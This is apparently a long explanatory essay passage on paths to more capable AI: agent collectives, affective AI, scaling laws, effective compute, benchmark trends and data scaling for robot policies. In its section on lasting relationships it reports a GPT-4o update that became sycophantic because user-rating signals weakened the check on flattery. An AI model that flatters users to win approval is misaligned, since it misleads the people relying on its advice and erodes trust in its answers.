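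The psychologists Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed six of the samples and concluded that they don't support a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. A larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), reported strong support for the factor across 1,356 groups. The way a group collaborated was the best predictor of *c*, followed by the skill of its members. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed a dataset of the same size and now favour three factors (memory, attention and reasoning) arranged in a hierarchy.

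Task choice probably explains part of the disagreement. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, review work that found a single factor only on tasks with a clear method and one correct answer. They also note that the test with photographs of eyes partly measures vocabulary. *High-performing teams*, an independent study, found no significant link between *c* and equal turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women in a group.

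The bigger limitation for AI is that these studies compare groups only with other groups. They don't address the matched-budget question, which compares a group with one much more capable person who has the same total working time. At most, they support the claim that how a team works together affects its results, and researchers still dispute the details.

### Google DeepMind's version

Genewein and colleagues make the same general argument with more attention to what is special about software. They use *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for a system about as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence for one that outperforms something like tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a problem for ten years. If individual models stop improving around the human level while effective compute keeps growing, developers could run millions of copies.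 Whether those copies would together be superintelligent is an open question.

They describe several forms this could take. AGI agents could form a *group agent*, such as a fully automated corporation, with goals and knowledge that no single member has. They could also trade in an agent economy, where prices and auctions direct work to whichever agent does it best. Or a central system could steer a large collection of near-identical copies.

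Human organisations struggle with the last form because people communicate slowly. A chief executive can talk to only a few people a day, so large firms need layers of managers. Software can take in several books in seconds, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee. Identical models can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights.

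The other advantage is that a developer can copy an agent along with everything it remembers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. Increasing the number of artificial researchers 18-fold might take hours if a company diverted existing computers to the job, or weeks if it had to install new ones. The artificial researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

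### What a thousand copies add

Genewein and colleagues doubt part of their own case. They think human groups outperform individuals mainly because many people can work in parallel and specialists know different things. Copies of one model can clearly work in parallel, but it is an open question whether they provide anything like specialisation, because the "specialists" in current systems are often the same general model with different instructions. They say the gains of today's AI groups often come from parallel work alone.

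Parallel work has a well-known ceiling. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel and n agents share that part equally, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

By Amdahl's law, if 90% of a task can be done in parallel, ten agents can finish it about five times faster than one agent, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times faster. The law leaves out the time agents spend coordinating, which would lower both figures.

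Copies can also check one another's work, but this helps less when they share the same mistakes. Suppose that n agents each estimate a quantity, that each estimate has error variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging the estimates of a hundred agents with independent errors cuts the variance to 1% of a single agent's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts the variance only to about 50%, and adding a million more agents would barely change it. Models with the same training data and weights are likely to have strongly correlated errors.

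Sometimes a problem can be solved just by making many attempts. If one copy has a 1% chance of finding a proof and software can check proofs, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of success. One copy could make the same 300 attempts in a row, so the group saves time but doesn't extend what the model can eventually do. Saving time can still be very valuable, and speed is part of Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence.

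Their discussion of concepts suggests a harder limit. They consider a modern model trained only on science from before Newton, and think it very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity. They suggest that groups of models might get past the human level even if individual models face such a barrier. That seems doubtful for identical copies, since a million of them would all lack the same concepts. The copies would have a better chance if they ran different experiments and learned different things from the results.

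Real specialisation is possible in principle, because developers could give one copy the equivalent of many lifetimes of experience in one field and then duplicate it as often as needed. Genewein and colleagues also note that division of labour frees up resources for new work. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food.

So far, putting many agents together hasn't produced much organisation. Evans and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of an agent society. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied its first months in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*. Moltbook had 1.6 million registered agents, but 93.5% of posts received no reply. A few popular accounts dominated the remaining conversations, with other agents commenting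 on their posts but not answering one another.

Lu and colleagues blame the pattern of connections, not the ability of the agents. In their tests of 22 models, a score for how evenly members take part in a group was the same for every model. But the experimenters largely fixed that score in advance by deciding who could talk to whom. Under identical conditions, almost no agents adopted a proposed norm with some models, while almost all did with others. So the choice of model mattered too, and spreading a norm is different from solving a problem.

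### Emotion as a guide to choice

Social perceptiveness, one of Woolley's disputed explanations for why some groups perform better than others, is also part of the case for affective AI. Its advocates claim that something like emotion would help a system learn and choose, that reading people's emotions is a useful capability, and that lasting relationships would give AI systems better context, better data and more trust.

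The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave the best-known evidence for the claim about learning and choice in *Descartes' Error* (1994). One patient, whom he calls Elliot, lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests but felt little emotion. He could no longer organise his working day, made ruinous business decisions, and lost his job and his marriage. Another patient with similar damage spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible appointment dates.

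Damasio proposes that past experience attaches a bodily feeling to each kind of option, and that this feeling rules out bad options early, so a person doesn't have to reason about all of them. He and his colleagues tested patients with a card game in which two decks paid large wins but lost money overall, while two others paid small wins and made money. Healthy players gradually moved to the profitable decks, but patients with this kind of damage kept choosing the losing ones.

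The neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) found a different explanation for the card game results. The losing decks start with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove those early wins, similar patients did as well as healthy people. The damage may therefore affect how people revise what they have learned, as well as what they feel, and the game can't cleanly separate the two.

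Ilya Sutskever described a case much like Elliot's to Patel in November 2025 and suggested that emotions might work like a *value function*. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward a system can expect from its current situation onwards:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the situation, r₁, r₂ and so on are the future rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A reward tells a system how well it has just done, while a value function predicts how well things will go. The system can learn from each step by comparing its prediction before the step with what it knows afterwards:

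error = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the new situation. Suppose a chess player has a 60% chance of winning, makes a careless move and now has a 10% chance. The only reward is for winning at the end, and γ is 1. The error is 0 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so the player can learn from the mistake at once without waiting to lose the game.

Sutskever contrasted this with a common way of training reasoning models, in which the model gets its only score after thousands of steps. With a good value function, the model could notice a hopeless approach much earlier. He thinks evolution built emotions into the human value function, and that emotions may work in a wide range of situations partly because they are simple. But he told Patel that machine learning has no great analogy for emotion, because value functions play only a small part in current systems.

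This is the affective claim most likely to raise general capability, because a system that learns more from each attempt could improve at many tasks. But such a system may be hard to build. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that training a model to judge intermediate reasoning steps was difficult and that an attempt to guide a search this way didn't scale. A bad value function can also make a model abandon a promising line of thought.

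It is less clear that success would count as a win for affective AI. The Go program AlphaGo had a network that evaluated positions, and people didn't think of it as emotional. Value functions are a standard part of reinforcement learning and don't require a system to feel anything or express emotion to a user. Sutskever's comparison is also more limited than Paolo and colleagues' argument that a system needs something at stake to care about truth, since a value function can predict any reward its designers choose.

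### Reading other people's emotions

Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the field of affective computing in her book *Affective Computing* (1997). She argued that computers need to recognise and express emotions to interact naturally with people and, drawing on Damasio, that truly intelligent ones may need emotions of their own. One of her examples is a computer tutor that detects whether a pupil is interested, frustrated or bored. A good human teacher would change the lesson in response, but a program that records only right and wrong answers can't distinguish a bored pupil from a confused one.

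Recognizing emotion would extend AI to teaching, care, sales and negotiation, and help an assistant work out what someone wants from a vague request. There is much less reason to expect it to improve a model's programming or mathematics. Picard's claim about recognition is also compatible with scaling, because a language model may learn how people feel and why from novels, letters and online advice, without any special design.

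The main obstacle is that no outward sign reliably shows what a person feels. Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and found that people often don't scowl when angry and often scowl for other reasons. A system that learns from labelled photographs may therefore learn what observers think a face means rather than what the person feels. Speech, words and context should help, but training still lacks the clear signal of success that made rapid progress possible in Go or speech recognition.

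### Relationships that last

Several companies have started from the idea that AI should get to know its users over time. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in 2022 with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan. The company released Pi, a supportive conversational assistant. In 2024, Suleyman, Simonyan and much of the staff moved to Microsoft, where Suleyman has continued to promote AI companions that remember people. A newer company, humans&, has founders from several companies, including Anthropic, Google and xAI. It says it wants to improve models' memory and understanding of users, and to train models over longer interactions.

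*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) compares people and AI systems to species that benefit from each other and models the relationship with equations. In its simulations, a partnership with suitable rules reached a stable, balanced state, while one without rules could end in domination or lock people into a relationship of little benefit. Mutual benefit is built into the model, so the simulations can't show that relationships make AI more capable.

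Context, data and trust need separate assessments. Context makes an assistant more useful straight away. One that remembers a user's last three drafts and knows her budget will give better advice than one that doesn't. But the underlying model is no more capable, and a good brief could supply much of the same information.

Data has more potential. Silver and Sutton want systems to learn from the results of their actions, and some results take months or years to appear. An assistant that recommends a career change in March could find out the following year whether the user is glad she took the advice. Training on many such outcomes might make models better at giving advice in general. The user would have to stay in touch and report honestly, but she wouldn't have to feel attached to the assistant. An accounting program in daily use could collect outcome data without any emotional bond.

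Trust mostly affects how much people tell a system and how much work they hand over to it. It can make the system more useful and increase the supply of data, but people can also trust a system more than its abilities justify. The data may also become less reliable, because a model that learns from the approval of attached users may learn to please them. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check, and that the model's memory of past conversations could sometimes make the problem worse.

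## How much of past progress came from computing power

Researchers have measured the effects of scaling for much longer than those of agent societies or affective AI. The earliest careful measurements were of how well a language model predicts text, and they are still the best evidence that more computing power causes improvement.

### What ten times the computing power buys

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be 0 if the model always gave the right token a probability of 100%, and 2 if it always gave it 13.5%.

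Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had up to 1.5 billion parameters and saw up to 23 billion tokens. The shape of the network, such as how many layers it had for a given number of parameters, made little difference to the loss, but scale made a large one. With plenty of data and a model of the best size for the budget, the loss followed a power law:

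L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. Using ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Using a hundred times as much cuts the loss by about 21%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times as much computing power.

The relationship held while computing power varied by a factor of a hundred million, with no sign of levelling off. Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must level off eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore adds a minimum loss to the formula. It also warns that the exponent can differ between training regimes, so the law may not hold beyond the range researchers have tested.

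### Why a small fall in loss can matter

An 11% cut in loss has a large effect because differences per token multiply over a whole text. If the loss falls from 2 to 1.78, the typical probability of the right token rises from 13.5% to about 17%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, this makes the probability of the whole passage about 3.6 billion times higher.

The loss also averages over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, and that a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 10% to 90%. Its average loss falls by ln(9)/1000, or about 0.002, which is a change of a tenth of one percent even though the model has learned arithmetic.

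Many tasks also need a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a 20-step problem about 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it will solve the problem about 67% of the time. A test that marks only the final answer will then make gradual improvement look like a sudden new ability. Genewein and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that at least some "emergent" abilities are products of this kind of scoring.

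Scaling laws predict the average loss well, but not which abilities will appear or when. Developers still find the loss useful. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026), OpenAI recently published how its pretraining *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, has improved over time, and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. But pretraining perplexity doesn't capture what a model gains from later training or longer reasoning.

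### The Chinchilla correction

Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so with a fixed amount of computing power, a bigger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the performance lost by stopping training early shrank quickly as runs got longer, and they recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make the model bigger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the computing power would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data.

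Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded instead that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the computing power should be used for about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and it beat the much larger GPT-3 too. Its smaller size also made it cheaper to run.

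The replication study *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) confirmed that a model's parameters and training tokens should grow roughly together, though models need fewer tokens per parameter when trained on higher-quality text.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared how much computing power each rule needs to reach the same loss. The corrected rule reduced this by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for models the size of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. Researchers count such gains alongside gains from hardware in a measure called effective compute, in which a fourfold saving counts the same as four times as much computing power.

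### Splitting the growth into factors

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three yearly rates. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. Together, these rates give a yearly growth factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10.

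The first two factors multiply to 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs. The figure for algorithms is less certain. Researchers estimate it by measuring how much less computing power later methods need to match a fixed result, such as the accuracy that the image-recognition network AlexNet reached in 2012. Genewein and colleagues describe this gain as about twice the rate of Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips. But if chips improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, improving twice as fast compounds to a factor of 2.25 a year, not 3.

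Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate a higher gain for modern models, about sixfold a year. Their estimate is also more uncertain because it depends on a capability scale pieced together from separate measures and on the computing power used for commercial models, which companies seldom publish.

Because the factors multiply, logarithms can show how much each contributes. The table keeps chips and spending fixed and varies only the estimate for algorithms.

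| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from chips and spending | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times (twice the rate of chips) | 8.4 times | 62% | 38% |
| 3 times (Genewein and colleagues) | 11.25 times | 55% | 45% |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 22.5 times | 42% | 58% |

On these figures, physical computing power supplied about half of the growth in effective compute, give or take a tenth. But its contribution is hard to separate from that of better algorithms, because finding them also takes computing power. Researchers need to run experiments to find better methods, and most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Growth in computing power also depended on better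 algorithms, since investors would probably have spent less on chips if the methods hadn't kept improving.

Effective compute is also only an input, and Genewein and colleagues think its exponential growth could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning and reasoning

For years, each new GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much computing power as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations for pretraining to continue the trend. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. This outside estimate covers only the final training run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more computing power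 on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI attributes this to developers finding a better use for the computing power. Until about September 2024, they typically spent a hundred times as much on pretraining as on post-training. Then new reinforcement learning methods produced "reasoning models", and tripling the computing power for post-training became at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold saving in pretraining a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.

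*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* finds that GPT-4.5 did as well as its computing power predicted, or better. The prediction is extrapolated from eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, and its methods can't have improved much in that time, so the differences between the models mostly reflect scale. Pretraining was still producing gains, although many people took GPT-5 as a sign that scaling had stopped working. Developers could get similar gains for much less money by other means.

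That route could stay cheap only while post-training used much less compute than pretraining. One estimate that Epoch AI cites puts the growth of post-training compute at tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and any further increase would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have since begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute. When OpenAI announced its September 2026 flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, it credited major investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers and users intend). This fits Epoch AI's prediction but doesn't confirm it.

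Test-time compute, the computing power a model uses to answer each problem, also became important in late 2024. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) added a note on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, whose results arrived after the report was written. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had thought was out of reach. He saw this as a sign that giving a model more computing power for each problem might overcome earlier limits. This makes each answer more expensive, but studies that Genewein and colleagues cite found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023.

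Strict supporters of scaling can say that computing power drove progress throughout and only moved from one stage to another. Critics can answer that in 2024 a new method came first and the computing power followed. Both are right about what happened, but they disagree about whether someone will find the next such method in time.

### The latest readings

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI released 15 months earlier, and above the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models. One record isn't enough to tell whether the trend has changed. Epoch AI has also moved the index to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified estimates of the index's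 uncertainty.

METR's time horizons have also been growing faster than its older estimate of a doubling every seven months. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relies partly on The Information, reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

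| METR estimate | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Older long-run estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, revised tasks (January 2026) | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Even people close to the work have underestimated this growth. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. In March she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 already had a measured horizon of about 12 hours.

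She didn't take that figure literally, though. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because there were few very long tasks and METR had often guessed, rather than measured, how long they would take a person. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend look steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

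Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal multiples of human time aren't equally hard to achieve. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early growth in horizons was easier than the time-horizon chart suggests. This doesn't apply to recent growth, since the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

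The technology writer Ramez Naam objects that the benchmarks are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds far shorter horizons in real work, and says that the gap is growing. OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark. METR's update seems to support part of this. Faisal reports that no model met the standard on tasks that depend on judgment.

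### One model, two scores

Both series usually test a model together with its scaffold, which can greatly affect the score. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

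In ARC Prize's Standard harness (another word for scaffold), a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
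|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter, which let the model keep its own earlier work. Extra computing power doesn't explain the gap, because the adapter run cost about $19,000 and the Standard run about $26,000. On the games solved in both, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Astra also did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Letting the model keep its earlier work raised its score more than any increase in test-time compute did.

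But the model mattered more than the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness could do for Sol, but tripling 7.8% would still give only about 23%. A good harness brings out ability that a model already has, and Astra had much more of it than Sol.

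The result also bears on Sutton's claim that language models don't learn what their actions will lead to. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels, and it summarized each game's mechanics as compact rules in its notes. That looks like learning from experience, at least within a single game. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

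### What the trends can't separate

The scaling-law experiments can support a causal claim because researchers changed one input at a time. In the long-run trends, all the inputs, including the number of skilled researchers, grew together and were often paid for by the same money.

The size of the final training run can't on its own explain why time horizons grew faster in the two and a half years after GPT-4 than before. Most of the best models from that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. The largest training runs of any kind grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold in total, but some of the resulting models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller rivals. Better methods and more computing power for experiments and reasoning are likelier causes of the acceleration. METR attributes much of the most recent acceleration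 at Anthropic to AI systems doing AI research, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Effective compute grows about tenfold a year by Genewein and colleagues' estimate, and METR's time horizon now grows at about the same rate, but this doesn't show that one drives the other in proportion. The match disappears if algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, because effective compute would then grow more than twentyfold. Any two quantities that grow exponentially will also line up on a chart, whether or not one causes the other.

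The measured tasks are almost all digital, so the trends also provide little evidence about whether the same growth in computing power would improve a robot's grip or an assistant's judgment about people.

### What could slow further scaling

Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla rule, which corrected Kaplan's, made data a tighter limit on scaling. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the Chinchilla rule requires twice as much text each year, or eight times as much after three years, while Kaplan's requires only about three times as much over the same three years. People don't write nearly fast enough to meet the Chinchilla rule, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

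Developers can train on text that models generate, but repeatedly training a model on its own raw output can make it worse. A more promising method is to use extra computing power to improve a model's answers and then train the next model on the best ones, much as game-playing programs learn from their own games. Video, simulators and reinforcement learning can supply more data. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it.

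Spending on training runs can't grow 2.5 times a year for long. At that rate, the cost of a $200 million run would reach about $20 billion after five years and nearly $2 trillion after ten. If spending stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at Genewein and colleagues' rates, effective compute would still grow about 4.5 times a year, so progress from scaling would slow a lot but not stop.

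If computing power grows 3.75-fold a year and chips become 1.5 times more energy-efficient each year, electricity use would still grow 2.5-fold a year. A training site that draws 100 megawatts today would then need about 1.6 gigawatts in three years. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But Genewein and colleagues warn that adding chips helps less and less if the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

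Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can mark, and Epoch AI notes that good ones take time to design and collect. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post about the January update, predicts that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. If METR's November figure is right, the slowdown hasn't happened yet. Tasks that call for judgment are harder to mark automatically, so more computing power may improve AI performance on them less than it has in mathematics and code.

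## Experiments on making robots general with more data and larger models

Language models could scale quickly partly because people had already written their training data. Robotics researchers have to produce most of theirs, and they have been testing whether training larger models on more data works for movement as it did for text. If robots become general mainly this way, then much of what people call embodiment is scaling applied to a new kind of data. If the gains don't extend beyond the training conditions, robots also need something else.

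### From camera image to motor command

A vision-language-action model usually starts out as a vision-language model, which developers have already trained on images and text from the web. They then continue the training with demonstrations. Typically a person steers the robot remotely through a task while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the movements. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions:

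π(a(t), …, a(t+H) | o(t), l)

Here o(t) is what the robot senses at time t and l is the instruction. The policy assigns a probability to each possible block of movements a over the next H steps.

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues describe how this works in π0.5, a model made by Physical Intelligence. The network takes in the images and the instruction and first produces a short sub-task in words, such as "pick up the spice bottle", and then a block of movements to carry it out. Each step in the block consists of 16 numbers: six for the position and angle of each of the robot's two hands, one for each gripper, and two for the movement of its base. The robot moves, its cameras take new images, and the cycle starts again.

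A model can produce those numbers by representing movements as tokens and predicting them one after another, as a language model predicts words. A small extra network can also start from random numbers and refine them in several steps into a smooth movement, a technique called flow matching. Physical Intelligence trains its π0.5 model to do both.

In this training, the model learns only to imitate what a person did in a similar scene and gets no reward for finishing the task. Sutton's complaint that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen next therefore applies to these robots too.

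### Why robot data are scarce

Training a robot policy requires images paired with exact movements, and the web has very few such pairs. A cooking video shows a hand chopping an onion but doesn't record the angle of the wrist. When a person steers a robot to collect these pairs, each hour of data takes an hour of both the person's and the robot's time.

Xia and Wong (2026), investors at the venture firm Fusion Fund, cite the roboticist Ken Goldberg's estimate that robots are 100,000 years of data behind language models in *具身智能的“大平行理论”会成真吗？*, an essay on whether robotics will repeat the rise of language models. The robotics company Generalist has collected about half a million hours, or 57 years. The shortage is real, although the comparison, like LeCun's byte count, measures the amount of data and not the information in it.

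Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) was an early attempt to fill the gap with web data. Google DeepMind reported that it succeeded in 62% of trials in situations missing from its robot data, compared with 32% for its predecessor. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses RT-2 to show that web data teaches a robot about things but not how to handle them. A model of this kind can obey "move coke can to Taylor Swift" because it has learned from the web what she looks like and from robot data how to move a can, but it can't untie a shoelace if nobody has demonstrated untying.

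Open X-Embodiment, also from 2023, tried to fill the gap with data from other robots. It pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. A version of RT-2 trained with the pooled data did about three times as well as the original on skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings. But models of this kind still need new data to work in a new place, according to *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). The study investigated how much data, and what kind, would remove that need.

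### More places beat more repetitions

The researchers, from Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes, collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They trained a separate policy for each task, without language instructions. In the main experiments, the robot had to pour water from a bottle into a mug or place a computer mouse on its mat facing forward.

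They collected up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each, and trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of those places. They then tested each policy in eight new places, with two new objects and five trials in each place. Testers gave points for each step of the task, which produced a score between 0 and 1. To keep the comparison fair, they ran trials of different policies in random order and started every policy from the same positions.

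The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

1 − score = β × N^α

N is the number of places and α is negative. For the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places. The score with 32 places was about 0.93, so on this curve the shortfall from 1 roughly halves each time the number of places quadruples. The researchers fitted the curve to six points and haven't tested the prediction.

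Collecting more demonstrations in the same places helped much less. With 8, 16 and 32 places, scores stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per place. Varying the objects within each place also stopped mattering once there were 16 places.

They then applied the recipe of 32 places and 50 demonstrations to towel folding and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both tasks in an afternoon. Success rates in new places were 87.5% for towels and 90% for chargers, compared with 85% for pouring water and 92.5% for the mouse.

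This is the best-controlled evidence in the field that a robot skill can improve predictably with more data, and it comes from a university group that doesn't sell robots. But the robot was tested only on skills it had practised. The researchers left out new tasks because they thought those would need data from thousands of tasks.

They also varied the size of the model, on the water task only. Enlarging the part that processes images raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90. Enlarging the part that generates movements didn't help, and the largest version did slightly worse than the smallest. Without pretraining on ordinary images unrelated to robots, the score fell to 0.03, so the robot's ability to see depended mostly on that pretraining.

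### Generalist's half-million hours

Generalist has tried to extend the recipe to many tasks at once. It pretrains its models on recordings of people's movements, captured with devices that the news report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as wearable pincers. Developers use robot data only when they adapt the models to a particular robot and task.

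Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces when it published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* in November 2025, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as the data grew, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. After the models were trained further on 16 sets of tasks, their error in predicting the next movement fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data, the same form as Kaplan and colleagues' law for text.

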